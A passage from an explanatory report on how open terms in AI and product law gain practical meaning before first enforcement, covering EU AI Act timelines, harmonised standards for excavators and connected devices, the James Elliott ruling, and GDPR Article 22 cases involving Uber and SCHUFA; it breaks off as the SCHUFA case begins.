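# How vague AI rules get their meaning between enactment and first enforcement

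## What happens between a rule's enactment and its first enforcement

Laws on artificial intelligence state many duties in general terms. They may require a company to keep a system under "human oversight" or take "appropriate" measures, often without the detail an engineer or personnel manager needs to act. That detail comes later, mostly from regulators, standards bodies, trade associations and the companies' own lawyers rather than from legislators. Much of this work happens in the interpretive window, the period between a rule's enactment and its first enforcement.

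The largest example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict product rules for a longer list of "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications, and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. Similar questions arise under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, New York City's 2021 law on hiring algorithms, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful models.

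### Four dates

Enactment is the day the legislature adopts a text. Entry into force makes the text part of the law, so authorities can start setting up the bodies it requires, though companies may not have any duties yet. A duty becomes binding on its application date, and an authority may investigate and penalise breaches from the enforcement date.

Even officials confuse entry into force with application. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 1 August 2024 as the date of entry into force, but says most of the rules "come into force" on 2 August 2026, meaning that they begin to apply then.

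The EU's AI Act dates from 13 June 2024. Two years later, the EU changed the Act's calendar through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have started to apply. The EU postponed those rules largely because the technical standards for them were late.

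| Duty | Binds from | Authorities can enforce from |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans (social scoring, for example) and staff AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties, for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency about chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
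| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

Developers of new general-purpose models had to meet their obligations for a full year before anyone could fine them. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission wrote that the obligations applied before August 2026 but that it "cannot take any enforcement actions" until then. After that, providers "not fully compliant on that date" would face fines. This wording suggests, but doesn't settle, that a company could fall short in late 2025, comply by August 2026 and avoid a fine.

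In the year before its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission's FAQ entry *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls them a "first tool of choice" and says they would continue after the powers took effect. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler.

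The bans had an even longer gap of eighteen months, for a less obvious reason. In the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act's chapter on penalties applies from August 2025. Most of the chapter on market surveillance, which gives national authorities their powers to investigate, applies only from the general date a year later.

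A high-risk system that reaches the market before the rules apply to it comes under them only if its maker later makes "significant changes" to its design. So a vendor who ships hiring software in November 2027 may stay outside the rules for years, depending on what counts as significant, which is also unsettled. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The time between a rule's adoption and the date it can first be enforced varies widely. Makers of hiring software will have had about three and a half years between the Act's adoption and the first day an authority can act against them, while makers of image generators had less than five months to prepare for the new ban on sexual images.

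### Why legislators use open terms

That ban contains an open term, a phrase that sets a goal without specifying what conduct meets it. An image generator that could foreseeably produce such pictures is not banned if it has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" and other safeguards to prevent them. The GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" but does not say how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. New York City's law covers hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The AI Act's requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively" is equally open.

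The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model shows why vague rules are hard to make precise. The Act says such a model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. When the European Commission tried to make this definition usable, it concluded that a precise list of capabilities was "not feasible". It decided instead that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

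The meaning of "general-purpose AI model" remained partly open even after the Commission set a computation threshold. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, even if it was trained with ten times the threshold amount, because its abilities are too narrow. A model below the threshold does qualify if it turns out to be unusually versatile. The Commission also changed the threshold after a public consultation, because it decided that some of the small research models it had used as reference points were unrepresentative. It expects to revise its approach as the technology develops, which would hardly be practical if Parliament had to amend the Act each time.

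Since the "New Approach" of 1985, EU product legislation has set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies, an approach the European Ombudsman has summarised in connection with AI standards. The 27 governments can also agree more easily on a word like "appropriate" than on a number.

Before a vague rule is first enforced, the burden of its vagueness falls on those who have to comply. Heise reported in *AI Act in practice* that the Act's undefined terms left companies and public authorities struggling to tell banned practices from high-risk ones that the law permits.

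Legislators sometimes amend a law to narrow a term themselves, which overrides every other reading of it. In July 2026, the European Union narrowed "safety component", a phrase that helps determine which AI in products is high-risk. AI used solely for convenience or quality control, for instance, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

### The documents that fill the gap

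Short of an amendment, seven kinds of text give an open term its practical meaning. The table ranks them by legal weight, strongest first.

| Document | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What a company gains by following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | For EU law, ultimately the Court of Justice; for state and city law, US courts | Lower courts and authorities that apply the same rule | The nearest thing to certainty |
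| Enforcement decision | The authority in charge of the law | The company it names | A worked example of what the authority accepts or punishes |
| Cited harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Nobody; use is voluntary | Presumption of conformity |
| Code of practice | Experts and interested parties, in a process the Commission supports | Nobody by law; the AI Office monitors those who sign | An easier way to show compliance, and perhaps a lower fine |
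| Guidelines | The regulator | Neither companies nor courts | A forecast of how the regulator will act |
| Official FAQ | The regulator | Nobody | A sign of the regulator's current thinking |
| Industry practice | Companies, trade associations, law firms, software vendors | Nobody, except through contracts | A shared reading to point to, with no legal protection |

A presumption of conformity is the strongest assurance of compliance a company can get without going before an authority or a court. To create one, the European Commission first asks the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN), its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, or the telecommunications body ETSI for a standard. Their committees draft it, and the Commission checks the result against the law. If the Commission approves the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a step called citation.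 A product that meets the cited standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission explains that when a firm follows a cited standard, the burden is on public authorities to disprove conformity. For example, if a firm that sells CV-sorting software follows a cited standard on human oversight, an authority that thinks the oversight is too weak has to show why. If the firm designed its own controls instead, it has to show that they comply.

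The European Commission's request to the standards bodies repeats the Act's limit on the presumption, which holds only for requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". A cited standard on quality management would therefore give the CV firm no presumption that it meets its duty of human oversight. A firm may also ignore the standards. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* points out that it can then interpret the Act itself with the help of books, legal opinions or guides from industry alliances, but none of these brings a presumption. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* reasonably calls standards "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty".

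Codes of practice give companies less legal protection than harmonised standards. The European Commission treats its code for general-purpose models as a temporary tool until such standards exist, and says that only the standards carry a presumption of conformity. Signing still has practical value, because the Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the code and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A developer that doesn't sign has to explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The code is not binding, but it has become a benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it. The Commission can also approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give the code general validity across the EU.

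Guidelines have less legal force. The European Commission states that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but also that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A company that departs from them can therefore roughly predict the AI Office's view, and may still win in court. The same holds for the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which the Commission released in May 2026, more than three months late, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

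The Court can get involved when a company challenges an EU decision against it or when a national court refers a question about what the Act means. Either way, the judges interpret the Act itself and may depart from the guidelines. If their reading of a term is stricter than the one in the guidelines, a company that followed the guidelines was in breach all along, although a heavy fine would then be hard to justify. If their reading is looser, companies have spent money on duties they never had. The Commission has said it will take such rulings into account when it revises the guidelines.

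Under the amended Act, a company that contests a fine the AI Office imposed over an AI system risks a larger one, because the Court may increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it. Many disputes may never reach court, since a company under investigation can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. The office must publish these decisions with the names of the parties, so one company's settlement could become its competitors' working definition of a vague term that no judge has reviewed.

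FAQs rank near the bottom in legal authority, but they still shape behaviour. When the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advised clients on how the AI Office would use its new powers, it relied on the FAQ entry about compliance dialogues because there was no enforcement record.

These texts appear in roughly reverse order of legal weight. Vendors and law firms can publish their interpretations within weeks of enactment. The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the duties began to apply. Enforcement decisions can only follow the enforcement date, and rulings on those decisions come later still. By then, companies have built products and signed contracts based on the less authoritative texts.

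### Who enforces

Under the GDPR, each member state has its own data protection authority. When a company operates across borders, the authority where it has its main EU establishment takes the lead. If the authorities disagree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they sit, can settle the dispute with a binding decision. Individuals can also sue, so a contested term may reach a court before any regulator has ruled on it.

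The AI Act divides supervision between EU bodies and national authorities, as the European Commission explains in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises most AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise nearly everything else, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. For example, the AI Office would generally supervise a chatbot made by the developer of its underlying model, while a national authority would supervise a start-up's chatbot built on a licensed model. Member states have been slow to set up their part of the system. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business news report, cites a European Parliament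 briefing that found only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

Each of the American laws has a single enforcer. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the hiring law and also wrote the rules that define its terms. Those rules bind employers, unlike the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. In California, only the Attorney General can seek penalties under the frontier AI law, and only through a civil action, so a judge is involved from the first case.

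For each of these laws, we ask who wrote the working definition and whether it held. A definition holds if the first authority or court to test it accepts the conduct of companies that relied on it. Some definitions go untested for a long time but still govern what companies do. No authority can test any reading of the AI Act's high-risk rules before December 2027.

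## Safety standards for machinery and connected devices

The EU wrote the AI Act's high-risk rules in the style of its older product laws, some of which are old enough that the European Commission has already reviewed how standards committees interpreted them. The Machinery Directive of 2006 requires that the driver of a machine can see well enough not to endanger anyone. The Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 requires that certain connected devices, such as routers and smart toys, protect networks, personal data and money. Engineers turned both duties into clauses and tests, and the Commission later decided that some of those clauses fell short of the law.

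### The New Approach of 1985

The European Community used to write technical detail into its directives, one type of product at a time. National ministers adopted the Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) partly to stop the "proliferation of excessively technical separate Directives". The resolution created the division between essential requirements in the law and voluntary standards that carry a presumption of conformity.

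The ministers also required the wording of essential requirements to be precise enough to enforce as it stood, so that a certification body could check a product against them even where no standard existed. Later laws have not always met that condition. A certifier cannot work out from the words "in complete safety" alone how much of the ground around an excavator the driver must be able to see.

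### From request to citation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) now governs the procedure. The Commission sends a standards body a request that fixes the content and a deadline, and the body has one month to say whether it accepts. A request can remain in use for many years. The Commission asked for machinery standards in a letter of 19 December 2006, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/546* (2026) still cited new standards on the basis of that letter.

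A technical committee then writes the draft. The standards bodies must encourage small firms, consumer groups and environmental and social organisations to take part, but this does not guarantee any of them a seat. The Commission monitors the work. When it requested standards for aggregates, the crushed stone used in construction, it asked for a work programme within three months, annual progress reports and the latest drafts, according to the European Court of Justice's *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016).

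Once a draft is complete, the national standards bodies put it out for public comment, a stage that CEN calls the enquiry. The scope can still change at this stage. For example, *EN 474-1:2022/prA1*, a draft amendment to CEN's standard for earth-moving machines, would add that the standard "does not deal with autonomous mobile machinery". Anyone who wants it to cover driverless excavators has to object during the enquiry.

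The national bodies then vote. Since a 2022 amendment, only their representatives may accept a request or adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard, so a company that helped write the text cannot vote on its adoption. The Commission and the standards body check the adopted text against the request. If the text satisfies the law, the Commission must cite it "without delay", and the presumption of conformity starts on the day of citation. The aggregates standard took almost five years, from the request in July 1998 through CEN's approval in September 2002 to citation in March 2003.

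A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, with detailed reasons, if it thinks a standard falls short of the law. The Commission consults a committee, normally made up of national officials, and then decides. It can refuse to cite a new standard or cite it with a restriction, and it can restrict or withdraw an existing citation. The committee only advises on new citations, but a large enough majority of member states can block the Commission from changing an existing one.

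A restriction is a short notice beside the standard's reference in the Official Journal. It typically names the legal requirements at stake and the clauses that do not give a presumption of conformity with them. The rest of the standard is usually unaffected. Manufacturers may still follow a restricted clause, but doing so no longer shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

### What a driver must be able to see

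Two essential requirements in the Machinery Directive deal with visibility. Under requirement 3.2.1, the driver must be able to see enough from the driving position to work without endangering anyone, including the driver, in any use the manufacturer can foresee. Requirement 1.2.2 covers the view of danger zones when the machine starts. Neither specifies a distance or a height. Like human oversight under the AI Act, these requirements depend on what a person is in a position to notice and act on.

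EN 474-1, the standard for earth-moving machines, supplied the numbers. Its clause 5.8.1, on the operator's field of view, referred manufacturers to an international test method called ISO 5006. CECE, the trade association of European construction equipment makers, described a key part of the test in its position paper *What to do with the restriction of harmonised standard EN 474-1* (2016). Testers check whether an object 1.5 metres high is visible when it stands one metre from the machine's footprint. Engineers can design to that requirement and inspectors can repeat the test. But a worker kneeling to lay a pipe is well under 1.5 metres tall, so a machine could pass even if its driver could not see that worker.

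The challenge to the clause began when a member of the public sent the European Parliament two petitions about fatal workplace accidents in Germany, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27* (2015). The petitioner blamed poor visibility from the driving position. The machines followed EN 474-1. The Commission examined the standard with the member states' representatives on the Machinery Directive's committee and concluded that machines built to it did not let the driver see enough to work without risk to the driver or others. Industry called the process a formal objection, but CECE stressed that market surveillance authorities, the national officials who check products on sale, had not started it. None of them had ever acted against an earth-moving machine over visibility.

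On 7 January 2015 the Commission kept EN 474-1 in the Official Journal, but with a warning that following clause 5.8.1 would no longer confer a presumption of conformity with requirements 1.2.2 and 3.2.1. The warning took effect on 28 January 2015, exactly fourteen months after the Commission first cited that version of the standard.

Manufacturers then had to assess visibility directly against the Directive. They had to judge the risks, consider what was realistically achievable and add technical measures where appropriate. CECE called the situation a "vacuum", and what filled it was informal advice. The market surveillance authorities, through their cooperation forum ADCO, recommended five things:

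- Drivers should see danger areas directly where possible, without relying on mirrors or cameras.
- The test object should shrink from 1.5 metres to 1 metre where necessary.
- Mirrors and monitors for the view to the rear should sit in front of the driver.
- Moving parts, such as an excavator's boom, must not block these aids.
- Nobody should design a system in which the driver looks into one mirror to see another.

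These recommendations were not binding, but CECE told its members to consider all five, while warning that the one-metre object was not technically feasible for every machine. The people revising ISO 5006 included them in their draft. For several years, therefore, the best available guidance on how much the driver must see was a list of regulators' suggestions that ranked far below the standard it was correcting.

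KAN represents occupational safety interests in German standardisation. Its *Earthmoving machinery* states that manufacturers "have to furnish more detailed evidence" of conformity. CECE maintained that they needed no additional documents. Both can be right, because the declaration and manual supplied with the machine stayed the same, but manufacturers had to do more analysis to support them. KAN also preferred cameras to mirrors wherever the driver has no direct view.

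Thierbach's *Earthmoving machinery* (2014) reported early agreement on an interim amendment to ISO 5006, but the restriction was still in place in April 2022, by then only for hydraulic excavators. The European Commission had made matters worse in October 2021 by moving to a newer version of EN 474-1 without a transition period and attaching a badly worded restriction. It conceded in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/621* (2022) that the text "confuses two separate shortcomings". One was the driver's view, and the other was that the standard did not require quick couplers, which attach tools to a machine, to have an active system to warn the operator of a bad connection. The Commission split the restriction in two and revived the older version of the standard for a year, backdated to October 2021, to give manufacturers time to adapt.

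The 2022 edition of EN 474-1 has no visibility restriction. Its only restriction, added in March 2026, concerns load tests and favours manufacturers. The standard called for tests at 125% and 110% of certain loads, which the Commission found disadvantaged manufacturers whose machines cannot lift that much. Under the Commission's notice, those figures are upper values and 100% is the minimum. The Commission in effect rewrote a number that CEN's members had voted on, rather than only striking out a clause.

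The 2006 definition of visibility remained valid for machines already sold, but not for new ones. CECE explained that the warning was not retroactive, so a machine that reached the market before 28 January 2015 kept its presumption of conformity, and an inspector had to judge it by the standard in effect at the time. Manufacturers who had followed the standard had to do more work, but they did not face penalties for relying on it.

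A newer case suggests that the Commission's approval is no firm guarantee either. In April 2022 the Commission cited EN 1501-5:2021, a standard for the lifting devices on refuse trucks, after finding that it satisfied the safety requirements it aimed to cover. In March 2026 the Commission concluded that the standard failed three of those requirements. Among other things, it did not ensure protection for workers who could become entangled in the lift while clearing spilt material or loading bulky rubbish by hand, particularly when the machine was in automatic mode. For almost four years, manufacturers who followed the standard had been presumed, without restriction, to meet those safety requirements.

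### Cybersecurity for connected devices

Article 3(3) of the Radio Equipment Directive has three requirements related to cybersecurity. Point (d) protects networks from harm, point (e) protects personal data and privacy, and point (f) protects against fraud. They had no practical effect until the Commission chose which products they would cover. It did so in Delegated Regulation 2022/30, adopted in October 2021, which set 1 August 2024 as the application date.

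The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by 30 September 2023, which would have given manufacturers ten months to prepare. By July 2023 it was clear that this plan would fail. The European Commission (2023) called the subject "very complex" and moved the application date to 1 August 2025. Its explanatory memorandum states that CEN and CENELEC had asked for the extension, that a further one was not justified, and that the Commission chose the date so that standards would be available before the duty applied. Some test laboratories already considered themselves ready. The Commission replied that manufacturers could still comply early.

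In theory the postponement was unnecessary, because the ministers of 1985 expected certifiers to work from the essential requirements alone when standards were missing. The Commission evidently did not think certifiers could assess a whole market of devices against a sentence about protecting networks from harm. The EU made a similar choice when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

The three standards, EN 18031-1, EN 18031-2 and EN 18031-3, each support one of the requirements. The European Commission (2025) adopted the decision citing them on 28 January 2025 and published it two days later, six months before the new application date. Under the original timetable, the duty would already have applied for six months with no cited standard. The citation came with these restrictions:

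| Standard | Part without the presumption | Requirement affected | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" | Networks (d), privacy (e) or fraud (f), depending on the standard | These sections comment on the specifications and do not set any |
| All three | Clauses 6.2.5.1 and 6.2.5.2, on passwords, if the user may choose not to set and use one | The same | A device without a password leaves the risk of unauthorised access open |
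| EN 18031-2 | Clauses 6.1.3 to 6.1.6, on access control in toys and childcare devices, if a parent or guardian does not control access | Privacy (e) | A manufacturer could follow the clauses without securing that control |
| EN 18031-3 | Assessment criteria in clause 6.3.2.4, on secure updates | Fraud (f) | No single method that the clause accepts is enough to protect financial assets |

The password restriction depends on the product's design. A company that makes every user set a password can keep the presumption, and the European Commission's *Guidance on the Application of the Harmonised Standards Series EN 18031:2024* advises manufacturers on how to avoid the restrictions. The notice on secure updates contains no such condition. The clause lists four ways to ensure an update is genuine: digital signatures, secure communication, access control and a catch-all for other methods. The Commission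 judged that none of them was sufficient alone where money is involved, and that the criteria therefore "do not properly address the relevant authentication risks".

Losing the presumption has more serious consequences here than it did for excavators. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute that advises exporters, explains that manufacturers who use the cited standards within their restrictions can declare conformity themselves. Other manufacturers need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to examine products. Whether a parent controls access can therefore determine whether a cheap connected toy needs an outside examination.

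The Commission restricted the visibility clause after people had died, whereas it found the weak points in EN 18031 while deciding whether to cite the standard. The earlier scrutiny left manufacturers little time to prepare, because nobody outside the process could be sure which clauses would count until January 2025. In Britain, which accepts radio equipment with the EU's CE mark, the UK government told businesses that authorities would focus at first on advice and support.

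The present definition may not last long. The Commission has since moved to repeal the regulation that brought the three requirements into effect, according to Product Compliance Institute's *Cybersecurity* (2025). The Cyber Resilience Act, a broader EU law on the security of digital products, is due to take over in December 2027.

### What the Court of Justice decided

It was long unclear whether the EU's highest court could interpret a harmonised standard, because CEN and CENELEC are private associations and compliance with their standards is voluntary. The question reached the court through a dispute over a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. James Elliott Construction had built the centre's floors on stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. Cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable, and the builder spent €1.5 million on repairs. Ireland's High Court found that the stone contained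 pyrite, a sulphur mineral, and that the stone's sulphur content breached the Irish version of the harmonised aggregates standard.

Irish Asphalt appealed, and Ireland's Supreme Court referred questions to the Court of Justice. It asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the standard, and whether a buyer could prove a breach only with the standard's own test, carried out when the stone was supplied. The High Court had relied on tests of stone dug out of the finished building.

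In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published "forms part of EU law". The Court reasoned that authorities use the standard to decide whether a product benefits from the presumption of conformity, so the standard has legal effects even though nobody has to follow it. A private body wrote the text, but the Commission initiated, managed and monitored the work, and the legal effects depended on the Commission's publication. The Court added that it can also interpret EU measures that are not binding.

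Under the ruling, member states also may not impose extra requirements for market access on a construction product covered by a cited standard. The Court pointed to a 2014 judgment against Germany for doing that. A weak standard can therefore keep protection low until someone successfully objects to it.

The judgment did not help Irish Asphalt in the contract dispute. The Court held that the presumption exists to let products circulate freely within the EU and does not oblige a national court to treat a product as fit for purpose under ordinary sales law. The standard's test method also does not bind a court deciding whether a seller kept a contract. A seller can therefore meet the regulatory requirements and still be liable to a customer for breach of contract. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, interprets the judgment as opening the way for the European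 courts to become more involved in technical standardisation.

People have to buy harmonised standards, even though the Court of Justice held in James Elliott that they are part of EU law. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four such standards under the EU's rules on access to documents, and the Commission refused. On 5 March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal, relying on James Elliott and finding an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards.

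Lawyers and standards bodies disagree about how far the ruling reaches. CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their national members, emphasised in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) that the judgment left copyright intact. Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) argues that the ruling obliges the EU to publish harmonised standards without waiting for requests and undermines their copyright protection, while conceding that its reach is ambiguous. The order itself supports CEN and CENELEC's narrower reading, since the Court granted access only to four documents that someone had requested. But the principle behind the order applies equally to any cited standard, including AI standards once the Commission cites them. Before the ruling, a person who suspected that EN 474-1 was too lenient would normally have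 had to buy both the standard and the test method it refers to just to find out how tall the test object was.

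## What counts as human involvement under the GDPR

The standard for excavators gave engineers a test object to measure against, but companies that let software make decisions about people have nothing comparable, because the GDPR does not work through harmonised standards. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU adopted that wording on 27 April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. The article's reach depends largely on the word "solely", since a company that gives a person some part in the decision may fall outside Article 22 altogether.

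The legislators gave only a hint of how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives two examples of decisions the article covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting "without any human intervention". On a literal reading, a company could avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "confirm" on every rejection the software proposes.

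Companies have good reasons to keep their decisions outside Article 22. A decision under the article is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. It has to disclose that it uses automated decision-making and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health.

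### What the authorities required before the rule applied

The national data protection authorities were the first to fill the gap, through a joint committee called the Article 29 Working Party, which the European Data Protection Board replaced in May 2018. The committee published a draft of its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, usually called WP251, in October 2017. It adopted the final text on 6 February 2018, three and a half months before the rule began to apply.

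The Working Party started from the literal meaning: a decision is solely automated if no human takes part in it. It then closed the obvious loophole. A company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and if an employee routinely applies machine-made profiles without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. For a person's part to count, the Working Party set these conditions:

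- Oversight of the decision must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture".
- The person must have both the authority and the competence to change the decision.
- The person should consider all the relevant data.

In the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data, companies should also record how far people take part and at what stage. The law firm Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* shows that the draft already contained the token-gesture wording, so the consultation did not soften it.

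A company can demonstrate a reviewer's authority with a job description and competence with training records, but demonstrating that the reviewer influences results is much harder. The Working Party set no minimum time per case and no share of recommendations that a reviewer should overturn. An employee who agrees with the software 99 times out of 100 may be careless or may be carefully checking very good software, and WP251 doesn't explain how to tell the difference.

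WP251 also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, although the article speaks of a "right", so companies must comply even if nobody complains. It read the contract exception narrowly, so that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if the company could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. But it accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to draw up a shortlist.

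The courts took years to test the Working Party's reading. The table counts completed months.

| Event | Date | Time since adoption | Time since application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final version of WP251 | 6 February 2018 | 1 year 9 months | Before application |
| Amsterdam District Court rules on Uber's reviewers | 11 March 2021 | 4 years 10 months | 2 years 9 months |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules on Uber and Ola | 4 April 2023 | 6 years 11 months | 4 years 10 months |
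| Court of Justice rules on SCHUFA, its first judgment on the scope of Article 22 | 7 December 2023 | 7 years 7 months | 5 years 6 months |
| Court of Justice rules on Dun & Bradstreet Austria | 27 February 2025 | 8 years 10 months | 6 years 9 months |
| Dutch authority fines Uber | 17 August 2026 | 10 years 3 months | 8 years 2 months |

### Who reviewed Uber's drivers

Uber told four of its drivers that it had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. The drivers went to court in Amsterdam, arguing that software had made the decision and that Uber owed them an explanation.

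*Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, summarises the two-stage process Uber described. Software called ERAF first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then examined the case. Internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's alert before confirming or ruling out fraud. Both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

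On paper, this process comes close to the human involvement described in WP251, because the people involved could say no and had to consider more than the machine's output. The Amsterdam District Court accepted it as meaningful human intervention in March 2021, based on Uber's own explanation, according to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making*.

Two years later the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. The barrister Turner (2023) quotes its conclusion that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them respond. The risk team worked in Kraków, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in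 which the team had spoken to a suspended driver and then decided on the basis of that conversation. (The same summary ends by reporting the opposite outcome, which contradicts its own account of the reasoning and the other reports of the case.)

The fourth driver lost. Uber said that someone had interviewed this driver before the company closed the account, and nobody disputed it. The court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

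The Court of Appeal applied WP251 more strictly than the District Court had. The District Court asked whether Uber had a procedure with people in it, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what those people had done in each driver's case. The Court of Appeal gave the interview a lot of weight, although WP251 doesn't list a conversation among its conditions for human involvement. Under the GDPR, the chance to give one's side is a safeguard for people whom a company has lawfully subjected to an automated decision, not a test of whether the decision was automated. A careful reviewer who never speaks to the driver might still count as human involvement, but Uber could not show that it had one.

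The same court ruled that day on two related claims, against Uber and its competitor Ola, over software that assigned rides, set prices, calculated ratings and scored drivers for likely fraud. It counted several of these processes as automated decisions too. The District Court had been more sceptical that such software affected drivers significantly, so the appeal rulings also broadened what counts as a serious enough effect under Article 22.

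Uber was slow to supply the information. In October 2023 a court found that it had not complied and owed €584,000 in penalty payments, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

A separate complaint, which a French human rights association brought in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, led to a far larger penalty. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, handled the complaint because Uber has its main EU establishment in Amsterdam. It fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026. Reuters ranks the fine as the second-largest yet under the GDPR (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews.

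According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French authority CNIL, the Dutch authority's decision covers temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. It found a "complete absence of human intervention" in them. CNIL's list does not include permanent closures for fraud, the kind of case Uber had said its risk team reviewed. The fine therefore confirms the least controversial part of WP251, that a process with no human involvement is automated, and gives companies little help in judging how much review is enough.

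The timing of human review matters. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," said Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch data protection authority, as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The Working Party had likewise written of a "prior and meaningful assessment". Platforms often suspend an account at once and investigate afterwards. On the Dutch authority's reading, a later review does not make the suspension lawful if it was serious enough to cost the driver income.

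### When a score is already the decision

WP251 places the relevant human involvement at the end of the process. In one of its examples, someone applies for a loan online and software produces a profile. Article 22 does not apply if an employee makes the decision based on that profile, but it does if the software decides and sends the answer itself.

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, relied on much the same division. It calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends the score to its customers, such as banks. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency for her data. It gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

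She complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse on 18 October 2018, less than five months after the GDPR began to apply. The authority rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed, and in October 2021 a court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice of the EU. The Court of Justice answered in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers generally call the SCHUFA judgment.

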